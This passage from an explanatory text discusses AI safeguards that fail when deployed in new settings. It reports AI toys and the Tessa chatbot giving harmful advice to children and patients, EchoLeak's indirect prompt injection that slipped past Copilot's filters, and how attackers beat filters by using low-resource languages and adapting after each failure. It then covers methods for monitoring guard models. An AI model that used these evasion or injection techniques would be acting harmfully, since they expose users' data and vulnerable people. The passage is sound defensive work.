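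A coalition of more than 155 child safety groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age range as 16 to 18. The older age range may satisfy a provider's rules, but it doesn't change who plays with the toy.

Shops reacted faster than most of the companies further up the chain. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged. By 3 December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and required sellers of AI toys to get approval first, as Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports. (California and New York have also passed temporary bans on some of these toys, which take effect in early 2027.)

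Miko, one of the eight brands, objected that it had outperformed leading general-purpose models in its own child-safety tests and that PIRG had called its safeguards the most consistent. PIRG recorded improvements in Miko 3, which had become less likely to protest when a user ended a conversation and now let parents switch off the chatbot entirely. Fairplay complained that Amazon had left a few AI toys on sale.

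### How often do children hear bad answers?

None of these tests gives a failure rate for real use. The closest figure comes from *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on media. Its researchers tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, on accounts with ages from 6 to 13, using both set questions and free play. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children, including risky advice and content about self-harm and drugs.

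Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that when a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested a roof or a window and added a warning to be safe. When asked, Bondu gave the location of unsafe objects and chemicals in the home. It advised asking a grown-up before touching sharp things but did not treat the question as a possible sign of self-harm.

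But the 27% depends on what the testers asked. If they had asked more about animal noises and less about drugs, the figure would have been lower for the same toys. A filter's precision depends on the base rate in a similar way.

Common Sense Media compares the 27% with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys said that a toy had made an inappropriate remark, and it concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the 27% is a share of outputs, while the 4% is a share of families. A family could hear hundreds of outputs a week, so if 27% of them were inappropriate in ordinary play, far more than 4% of parents should have noticed something. However, a third of the parents were unsure, which is unsurprising because parents are often out of the room when their child uses the toy. The true rate in ordinary play is probably well below 27%, but the poll is too weak to establish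 how far below.

Even a low rate could affect many children. In Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), nearly half of parents had bought or considered buying such a toy. Suppose that a toy gives a harmful answer in 1% of conversations, that each conversation is independent of the others, and that a child has one every day. The probability of at least one harmful answer within a year is

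1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%

One explicit answer proves that a toy can produce it, but a test with no failures is only weak evidence that the toy is safe. If a toy fails in 5% of conversations, a tester who holds 30 conversations will see no failure about 21% of the time, since 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

The toy companies are in a better position to measure how often their toys give bad answers. Grem and Bondu both keep transcripts, so their makers could, with parents' consent, have people read a random sample of real conversations and count the bad answers. That would raise serious privacy problems, and 42% of the parents in Common Sense Media's poll wanted AI toys to save no data.

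### A chatbot built for teenagers

Safeguards can still fail when they are designed for the new users from the beginning, which is the obvious remedy. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot with extra protections and alerts for parents. Common Sense Media tested it and published the findings on 7 October 2026. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role play, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). But alerts meant to warn parents of a risk of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder did not work as intended, and neither did the support for teenagers in crisis. The chatbot still talked like a friend to users who treated it as a person, although OpenAI had promised to prevent it from suggesting that it had feelings for them.

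OpenAI rejects the results, saying that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. If so, that would largely explain the missing alerts. It would explain the friendly tone only if the protection against it also depends on the parental controls being active, which OpenAI's reply does not make clear. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, which seems more likely to soften its criticism than to sharpen it.

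If the controls take time to start working, as OpenAI said in its defence, families have no protection during that time, and parents will assume the controls are already working unless the app clearly shows otherwise. Even the testers, who were looking for faults, apparently did not realise they had to wait.

### Tessa

Patients can lose protection in the same way as children. This happened in 2023 with Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Unlike any AI toy, Tessa had been tested in a randomised trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022). The trial assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. After three and six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more in the chatbot group. The difference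 was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The Tessa in that trial could give only replies that experts had written in advance. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added a feature that generated answers to users' questions. Its chief executive told NPR in June 2023 that the feature was part of a 2022 systems upgrade and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA replied that nobody had told it about the feature and that it would not have approved the change.

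In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was winding down a helpline staffed by people. Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, tried NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, which advised her to count calories and aim for steady weight loss. Doctors give many adults such advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell published the results, and NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

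The trial was still good evidence about the scripted lessons it had tested on women who were at risk of an eating disorder but not yet ill. It had not tested generated answers or included people who already had an eating disorder, some of whom would turn to a charity with NEDA's name. It also compared Tessa with a waiting list, so it could not show how Tessa would do in place of a trained volunteer. Anyone who had reread the approved script in May 2023 would have found no dieting advice, because that advice came from the part Cass had added.

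## Safeguards exposed to attackers they were not built for

Sharon Maxwell got dieting advice from Tessa without having to trick it. Other people deliberately try to get past safeguards, and a developer can accidentally give them access, for instance by connecting an internal tool to the internet.

### Average recall and the weakest case

When harm is accidental, harmful messages arrive in whatever mix users happen to produce, and a filter's average recall on that mix predicts how many will get through. An attacker chooses the message. Suppose that a filter catches 99% of harmful messages in English but only 40% in Welsh, and that 1% of harmful messages are in Welsh. (The numbers are invented.) Its average recall is

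0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 98.4%

The 98.4% recall is the right figure for estimating accidental harm. But an attacker can use a translation program to write in Welsh, where the filter's recall is 40%. If other attackers do the same until half of all harmful messages are in Welsh, average recall falls to about 70%, even though the filter hasn't changed. A developer who measured recall on last year's traffic would still believe it was 98.4%.

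Weak spots like this are not hard to find. Young's tests showed that guard models can do much worse on new prompts, and an attacker can keep writing them.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try again. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The chance that at least one attempt goes undetected reaches 90% after 22 attempts. Raising recall to 99% cuts that chance to just under 10% for ten attempts, but it returns to 90% after 230 attempts, which a program can easily make.

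Real attempts are seldom independent, so the true probability may be lower or higher than 65%. It is lower if the filter treats all versions of a request alike. Suppose it flags every wording of nine requests in ten and no wording of the tenth. Its recall is still 90%, but someone who wants one particular thing has a 10% chance of getting past it, whether they try once or ten times. Providers may also block an account after a few flagged requests, which limits the number of attempts.

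The probability is higher if attackers learn from their failures, as they do in the adaptive attacks that Kramár and colleagues' probes barely reduced. If the chance of success starts at 10% and rises by five points after each failure, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 98%. Once a wording works, the filter's recall against it is close to zero, and the attacker can reuse or publish it. The 65% therefore illustrates how quickly repeated attempts raise the chance of success, but it is a poor estimate for any actual filter.

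### A database built for trusted networks

Ordinary software had this problem long before AI systems did. Redis, a database program that many websites use for data they need quickly, is designed for trusted clients inside trusted environments, according to its written threat model. Visitors' browsers normally connect to the website, the website's software connects to Redis, and a firewall blocks all other access to Redis. A client can delete the whole data set with a single command, which is acceptable as long as only the website's software can send it.

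Many owners nevertheless left Redis open to the internet. It kept answering the website's requests as usual, but it also answered requests from strangers. Attackers broke into large numbers of these servers and sometimes demanded money. Redis was working as its developers intended, but it depended on a missing firewall, much as the Therac-20's routines depended on interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked.

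The developers responded by adding "protected mode" in version 3.2.0. If Redis starts with its default network settings and no password, it answers only programs on the same computer. Anyone else gets an error message explaining the problem and how to fix the configuration. An owner who forgot the firewall therefore finds out when first trying to connect from another machine, whereas earlier versions gave no warning. Administrators can still override protected mode, and the developers expect it to reduce such incidents but not end them.

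### Copilot and mail from outside

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a RAG system that searches employees' email and files to answer their questions. Only signed-in employees can use it, and it can read only what the employee could open. These restrictions are usually enough for a search box, because search results do nothing until a person acts on them. But a language model may follow instructions in the text it reads. Anyone can email an employee, so an outsider without access to Copilot can still put instructions in its prompt. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

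*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the security company Aim Security used this weakness in January 2025. A single email could make Copilot gather confidential material from the employee's messages and files and send it to an outsider. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question. At most, they would have seen what looked like a broken link or image in the answer.

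The attack got past three safeguards that Microsoft had added against outsiders: a filter for planted instructions, another for links in Copilot's answers, and a restriction on which websites an answer could contact.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. The flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE (2025), a database that republishes the official record, lists two severity scores out of 10: 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They differ partly because Microsoft counted the damage as spreading beyond the component that contains the flaw, which seems more accurate for an email that exposes a company's files.

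Nobody seems to have used the flaw to steal data. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Microsoft runs the service and could search its own records, so its statement carries some weight. Customers would have had more trouble checking for themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains why, using a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025, and there are no known victims.

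After the repair, Microsoft reported more flaws in Copilot that could leak information. Its advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in May, describes one. In June, Microsoft published another advisory under the same title, on a flaw that again allowed an unauthorised attacker to obtain information over a network.

### Tool servers built for one user

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools for tasks such as searching a database or running a command, and the agent calls the ones it needs. The first version of the standard did not require a server to check who was calling. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this to the protocol's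 original use, connecting programs on one computer, where the user's own software starts the server and both run in the same trusted environment.

Developers then began to put MCP servers on networks so that online services and cloud agents could use them. A March 2025 revision of the protocol prescribed a login standard called OAuth, but the protocol does not require servers to ask for a login, according to *MCP Servers on the Internet* by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Censys had found 12,520 MCP services by 28 April 2026, four days after it started looking. Of these, 1,056 offered direct access to databases, and 687 offered control of the computer itself, for example by running commands. Censys read the lists of tools but did not try the tools, and some of the services were probably decoys or empty templates.

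Estimates of how many servers lack protection vary widely because researchers have counted different things:

- *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found settings that open them to the network without protection in about 7%, after correcting for false alarms. Much of that code may never run anywhere but on a developer's laptop.
- Zhou and colleagues looked only at servers that were live on the internet. Of 7,973, 40.55% asked for no credentials at all.
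- *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a password or key.

For someone deciding whether to worry about a server that is already online, the 40.55% is the most useful of these figures.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the unprotected servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one belonged to a company's customer records system. The company had meant it for internal use and had not set up a login, so anyone able to connect to it could look up more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Zhou and colleagues alerted the company, and the flaw is now recorded as CVE-2025-61510.

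Such a server can also defeat safeguards on the systems behind it. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out that some MCP servers ask callers for no credentials but log in to other systems with their own. An unknown caller may then be able to read a database through the server, even though the database correctly checks the server's password every time.

The security company GreyNoise set up decoy MCP servers and saw no attacks specific to the protocol, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (November 2025). Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes 35,000 attack sessions on other decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. The campaign sought out exposed language models and MCP servers and sold access to them. An owner who had taken a few uneventful months in 2025 as proof that an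 open server was safe would have been relying on a temporary lack of attackers.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes later attacks on decoys that ran LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models and stores the keys to them. Attackers used flaws in its MCP functions to get in and install cryptocurrency-mining software. In one of these flaws, LiteLLM's access check failed open, granting unrestricted access when it could not verify a caller's credentials. Decoys record what attackers attempt rather than what real owners lose, but Wiz adds that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that exploit another of the flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reported the findings in September 2026.

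Operators can fix this by requiring a login or taking the server off the internet, though a login alone may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws in their login processes, with at least one in every server. *Same Name, Different Server* found no case of "tool poisoning", a much-discussed attack that hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. Its scanner may have overlooked some cases, but missing logins are clearly more common.

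### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can answer messages, change files and run commands. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each installation serves one person, or a team whose members trust each other, and that everyone who can message the agent can use all its tools.

The developers designed the agent to run locally or behind a protected connection, but it spread quickly after its launch in November 2025, and many owners made it reachable from the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted more than 21,000 such installations by 31 January 2026, though some may have required a password. MITRE (2026) describes how a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels that month and demonstrated, without stealing anything, that an outsider could read the credentials for connected applications and take over the agent.

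OpenClaw automatically trusted connections from the owner's own computer. Some owners put a proxy in front of it, a program that passes on traffic from elsewhere, which could make strangers' connections look local. OpenClaw no longer treats traffic as local if it comes through a proxy the owner has not approved, and it rejects such traffic altogether if the owner has switched off the login.

A standard OpenClaw installation today accepts connections only from the same computer and answers unknown senders with a pairing code. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the container images, packaged versions that people often run on servers, deliberately accept outside connections by default. An owner who moves the agent from a laptop to a container therefore has to add a login to replace the built-in limit on outside connections.

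Running an agent locally did not rule out attackers either. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned of a flaw that let a malicious web page take control of an installation, even one that accepted only local connections. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before it became public in February. People browse the web on the same computers that run their agents, so a local installation was already exposed to material from strangers.

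Conveniences meant for a single user can be hard to remove. Langflow, a program for building agents, logged users in automatically by default. Strangers could get full administrator rights this way, according to an October 2026 IBM bulletin described in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026). Earlier fixes had made each login expire sooner, but Langflow still gave one to anyone who asked.

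### What additional layers are worth

A filter that attackers can get past can still be useful. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker needs ten attempts on average instead of one. Each attempt takes time and risks losing an account or alerting the operator, and some attackers will give up or look for an easier target. A filter is also usually one of several layers. The table shows what a second layer adds to a filter that stops 90% of independent attempts.

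| Second layer | One attempt gets through | At least one of ten gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 65% |
| Stops 90% of what the filter misses | 1% | 10% |
| Stops half of what the filter misses | 5% | 40% |
| Misses everything that the filter misses | 10% | 65% |

Any of these second layers could have a recall of 90% when tested alone, but its usefulness depends on its recall on the attempts that the first layer missed, which developers seldom measure.

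Two layers share a weakness when the same cause defeats both, as with Ariane 5's identical units or guard models trained on similar examples. Layers of different kinds can share a weakness too. Redis describes its password as a redundant protection in case the firewall fails, and it does protect against most intruders. But the password is sent unencrypted unless the owner sets up encryption, so an attacker who has got far enough into the network to read its traffic can also read the password.

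Copilot's three safeguards did quite different jobs, and the attack still got past them all. Suppose that each of three independent layers stops 90% of attempts. If the attacker has to beat all three at once and learns nothing from a failure, success takes 1,000 attempts on average. But if the attacker can see which layer stopped an attempt and keep whatever worked against the others, each layer takes about ten attempts, or 30 in total. Aim Security seems to have worked this way, since Reddy and Gujral describe an intermediate version of the attack that still needed the employee to click on a link. Attackers can also often practise on their own copy of a product, which keeps their failures out of the victim's records.

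The layers probably made the attack harder. It took a team of professional researchers several steps, and there is no sign that criminals found the flaw first. Layers protect less when one method works on many victims, because the attacker has to develop it only once. Every MCP server responds to the same opening message, as Wiz notes, so a single program can search the whole internet for open ones.

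Some layers of defence can work without recognising an attack. OpenClaw advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then what it can reach, and only then to think about the model, on the assumption that someone will manage to manipulate the model. For example, an attacker cannot get payroll files from an agent that has no access to them, however the request is worded. But such limits also make an agent less useful. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside mail separate from a company's internal documents in Copilot's prompt, and they accept that Copilot might then ignore information the employee needs.

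## Testing and recalibrating a safeguard in its new setting

A filter's score on somebody else's test is a poor guide to how it will do in a new product. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, but only 54% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo, a test for agents. It wrongly blocked about the same share of harmless items on both (9% and 10%). Anyone who reuses a filter has to measure it again, and can start before launch.

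### Collecting local examples

The team first collects messages like those the new product will receive and labels them under the new policy. It then measures recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold the product will use.

Small samples give rough answers. If the filter catches 90 of 100 harmful messages, the standard error of its recall is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 6 points either way. The true recall could easily be 84% or 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, so a margin of 3 points needs about 400 harmful messages and a margin of 1 point about 3,500.

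As with the toy tests, a perfect result leaves some doubt. If a safeguard makes no errors on n examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a team that sees no misses in 300 examples can't rule out a miss rate of 1%.

Harmless messages are easy to find, but at a base rate of 0.1% a team would have to read about 100,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones. The team can't use only messages that the filter has already flagged, because those exclude the harmful messages it missed.

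Many teams ask a language model to write the missing examples, which can introduce faults that don't show in the final score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes several in its own data. When GPT-4o reworded harmful prompts, about 14–20% of the results were refusals. In another set, the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless padding in 200 of the 300 long texts labeled harmful. A filter that correctly let those 200 through would have been scored as missing them.

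The study discarded every supposedly harmless prompt that its filter scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. This was defensible for setting an alarm's threshold, but a team that built a test set this way would delete the false positives it wanted to count.

Even clean synthetic examples may differ from what users write. In the IBM experiments, machine paraphrasing alone cut recall by 26 points. A team should read a sample of its synthetic examples and report results separately for real and synthetic messages.

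### Running the filter without letting it act

In a shadow deployment, the filter scores live traffic and the team records its verdicts, but the product ignores them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a new Anthropic filter this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Testing on a public dataset can't replace this step. They had set two of their earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Both refused less than intended, but a filter calibrated this way for another product could refuse more.

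Shadow running also exposes faults that nobody thought to test for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an agent monitor with a rule against repeated boilerplate text. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule fired on a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. The false alarm would have recurred daily, but the developers fixed it at once, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days.

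Those quiet days alone could not show that the monitor still worked, but the developers had also rerun a small test with known answers after the fix, and the monitor caught all six faults. That result is reassuring, though it is still compatible with a recall as low as 61%.

Shadow running complements prepared tests. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which tested updates to agents that control robots, shadow running revealed an average of 17 cases of policy drift per run that isolated tests had missed. To measure the error rates of an old and a new filter, someone still has to label a sample of messages, including messages that neither filter flagged. The share of traffic that a filter blocks is not an error rate, as *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out, and neither is the share on which the two filters disagree.

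### Watching the scores after launch

Traffic may change again after launch, and correct labels arrive late or never. A cheap monitor compares the filter's recent scores with scores from a period when the team had checked its work. Let F(x) be the share of scores at or below x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

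If 95% of the reference scores but only 70% of the latest 100 scores are at or below 0.2, D is at least 0.25. Each new message's score replaces the oldest of the 100. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a level rarely reached on harmless traffic.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tested this monitor on four filters and five kinds of change, in 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised its alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The other runs all failed because of false alarms rather than missed changes. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 messages.

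These results overstate how well the monitor works, because all the earlier prompts were harmless and nearly all the changed ones were harmful. In a simulation with smaller changes, the monitor detected 80% of cases only once changed prompts reached about 20% of traffic. Few products would see that much harmful traffic, and a filter could lose most of its recall without triggering the monitor.

Ordinary variety in harmless inputs can also trigger the monitor. When the study mixed harmless chats, code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on that mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The monitor's threshold, like the filter's, needs to be recalibrated for each new setting.

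An alarm means that the scores have changed, so the team then has to label recent messages to find out whether the filter has got worse. Alarms from MOOD's detectors for unfamiliar input need the same follow-up. If the cause is a model update, the team can reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim found this much safer than rescaling the scores on live traffic, which overshot its target by a factor of about 5 to 10.

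### Letting the filter abstain

A filter can also abstain from classifying a message. Conformal abstention starts with calibration messages with known labels. For each one, it computes a strangeness value, which is 1 minus the probability the filter gave the correct label. The method then finds a cutoff that about 90% of these values do not exceed.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.3. If the filter gives a new message an 80% probability of being harmful, it keeps the label "harmful", which has a strangeness of 0.2, and drops "harmless", which has a strangeness of 0.8. It therefore classifies the message as harmful. At 50%, it drops both labels and abstains, perhaps passing the message to a person. It also abstains if it keeps both labels. As long as new messages come from the same distribution as the calibration messages, the kept labels will include the correct one about 90% of the time, a share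 called the coverage.

A distribution shift removes the guarantee. The usual repair is to give more weight to calibration messages that resemble the new traffic. The same study tested this on four filters under three kinds of shift. Judging by its figures, coverage was at least 90% after reweighting in only two of the twelve combinations, and in one of those the shift had not lowered it below 90% to begin with. For Llama Guard 3 on paraphrased prompts, coverage after reweighting was 19%.

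For three of the four filters, the reweighting method could perfectly distinguish calibration messages from new ones, so it gave every calibration message the same minimum weight and changed almost nothing. Compressing each message's representation to 32 numbers raised Llama Guard 3's coverage on one kind of change from 55.5% to 88.5%. The test was harsh because all the calibration messages were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Still, a team would get no error message when the method failed, so it should check coverage on newly labeled messages before relying on the method.

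### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) presents RCV, a method for detecting where a filter disagrees with the deployer's own policy. RCV trains a separate probe on the filter's activations for each type of verdict, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Both probes are trained on examples labelled under the policy. If the probe estimates that a verdict is less than 50% likely to be right, RCV reverses it.

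| Filter and test data | Agreement with policy | Missed harmful items caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
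| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in every case, though Beaver also blocked about five times as many harmless items. A version that used only the filter's confidence score caught fewer of the missed items every time, so the activations add information that moving a threshold could not. A language model produced the policy labels, which matched human labels on 92–93% of items.

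RCV can also monitor for drift. Sandoval and Topcu slowly raised the share of a new category of harm in Llama Guard 3's traffic from zero to 30%. RCV detected the change in all 100 runs, when the new category had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic and about 420 items of it would have arrived. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 clean streams. A KS test on the filter's scores detected all 100 changes slightly later, at a median of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms. For detecting drift alone, the simpler KS test looks like the better choice.

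RCV's extra value comes from its repair step, which retrains the probes on newly labelled messages. The repair succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels, but success meant staying within five points of the old recall and false-positive rate. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79, and each measurement on 300 labels had a standard error of 3–7 points. In some tests, the researchers added each new harm to the monitor's baseline for normal traffic before introducing the next, and two later harms then raised no alarm.

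A company that buys a filter as a service usually can't read its activations. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, predict errors from the message and the verdict alone. They tested their correctness models on three guard models and 13 public datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, did best:

| Guard model | Verdicts that were right | Best accuracy in predicting whether a verdict was right |
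|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% |

A filter has only two possible verdicts, so a correctness model that calls one wrong is in effect giving the other. This makes it a second filter, and it may share the first one's blind spots. Smaller models that output a probability were off by at least 20 points on average, so a team can't add up their estimates to learn its filter's real accuracy. The estimates were still useful for ranking verdicts. With the best models, a team that accepted only the verdicts ranked most trustworthy, and tolerated 15% errors among them, could keep 37.5–52.0% of all verdicts and send the rest elsewhere for checking.

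### Changes that leave the scores alone

Suppose a regulator bans a bank's chatbot from discussing individual shares, starting on Monday. Customers ask the same questions as on Friday, the chatbot gives the same answers, and the filter gives those answers the same scores. Many of the answers now break the rules, but a monitor would not detect this because the data it reads has not changed.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why a label-free monitor can't detect a change in P(y | x) if P(x) stays the same, whatever statistic it uses. Anything the monitor computes is a function of the inputs x, so the distribution of its results stays the same too.

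Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, showed this with models that classify rows of tabular data. They changed which labels were correct without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, yet on nine of ten datasets their monitor reacted no more than it did when nothing had changed. On the tenth, their sampling had slightly altered the inputs, and the monitor detected that. The monitor also gave false alarms half the time when a change in the inputs did no harm.

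The same limit applies when people phrase harmful requests in new ways and a filter gives them the same scores as harmless ones. A monitor that analyzes the text might detect this change in the inputs, but one that uses only the scores will not.

### Planted test cases and human review

Detecting that a rule has changed requires new labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes this point about medical software and suggests using cheaper approximate labels, such as those from simple rules or other models. These labels help only if they follow the new policy.

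One source of labels is a set of test messages with known answers that the team sends through the live product. They should take the same route as users' messages, because a test on a separate copy would miss a filter that someone had disconnected in the live product. Klymok found his inactive content filters in much this way. An unchanged filter should normally classify the same text the same way, so if the team reuses a fixed set of messages, even one changed result is worth investigating.

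Measuring recall requires new test cases. Suppose the team writes 20 new harmful messages each week and investigates if the filter misses six or more. If recall is still 90%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks. The test will almost certainly detect a drop to 30% in the first week, but each week it has only about a 20% chance of detecting a drop to 80%.

Planted cases can't represent harms that their writers haven't thought of. Faulkner and colleagues similarly object that auditing live systems with constructed probes measures performance on the probes, not on users' traffic. Planted cases also need new labels whenever the policy changes, and they lose their value if developers tune the filter on them.

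People can find unexpected misses by reading messages that the filter let through. The security company Sangfor reports in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) that between April and June 2026 it had to update its guard model for 15 kinds of threat after the live version missed attacks. Its automated process handled 14, and staff took over the last, an attack in a language with little training data.

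Reviewing a random sample of the messages a filter passes is a slow way to detect a drop in recall. At a base rate of 1%, the filter in the earlier example, with 90% recall, passes about 98,000 of 100,000 messages, and only 100 of those are harmful. A person who reads 300 of the passed messages will find no harmful ones 74% of the time. If recall had fallen to 30%, that person would still find none 12% of the time. Reading 3,000 would separate the two cases clearly, with about 3 harmful messages expected at 90% recall and 21 at 30%, but at two minutes per message it would take 100 hours.

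*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a way to label fewer messages. The team divides its traffic into groups, for example by language, and within each group picks likely errors more often. It then corrects for the uneven selection, so a message with ten times the usual chance of being picked counts a tenth as much. On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. Gains on other datasets were often smaller, and on one dataset a simpler method without groups did better.

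None of their tests involved a safety filter. Teams often use a classifier's own uncertainty to guess where its errors are, but this is harder with safety filters because, as Sandoval and Topcu note, the harmful items they miss tend to get confident "safe" verdicts. A separate correctness model may be a better guide. Its poor probabilities matter less here, because the weighting corrects for them as long as every message has some chance of selection.

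### Choosing a method

| Method | Labels | Access to the filter | Traffic | Change it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local test | Hundreds | Verdicts | Realistic sample | Poor recall or many false positives before launch |
| Shadow deployment | Only to measure errors | Verdicts | Live | Unexpected flags on real messages |
| KS test | None for routine use | Scores | Live | Large change in scores |
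| Conformal abstention | Calibration set | Scores; representations for reweighting | Live | None by itself; it sets aside doubtful messages |
| RCV | Policy examples, then about 600 per repair | Activations | Live | Verdicts against the policy; new harms |
| Correctness model | Labelled data from elsewhere | Verdicts | Live | Individual verdicts that are probably wrong |
| Planted cases | Known answers | Verdicts | None | Disconnected filters, updates, known weak spots |
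| Review of unflagged messages | New ones all the time | Verdicts | Live | Any kind of miss, including under a new policy |

A small team with a purchased filter could reasonably start with a local test and a short shadow deployment, then continue to plant test cases and review a modest number of unflagged messages. The KS test is easy enough to add if the vendor supplies scores. RCV makes sense mainly for companies that host their own guard model and can label several hundred messages after each alarm.

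Privacy rules may forbid staff from reading users' messages at all. A correctness model can still rank the filter's verdicts, and planted cases can show that the filter is connected, but neither measures recall on real traffic. The team could ask some users to agree to a review, although people who send harmful messages are probably less likely to agree.

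## Written limits and responsibility for checking them

A local test covers only the kinds of messages the team thought to collect. The team can choose those messages better if the filter's maker has written down where it expects the filter to work. Builders of trains, factories and cars have long had rules for this because they also buy safety components that someone else designed for another machine.

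### When a good record counts

A proven-in-use argument is the claim that a component is safe enough for a new application because it has already run for a long time without dangerous failures. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, work out when such an argument is valid. They start from the fact that a program normally gives the same output for the same history of inputs. It fails on some histories and not on others, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random. The failure rate therefore depends on the users as well as the program, as the students using the Therac-20 in Chicago showed.

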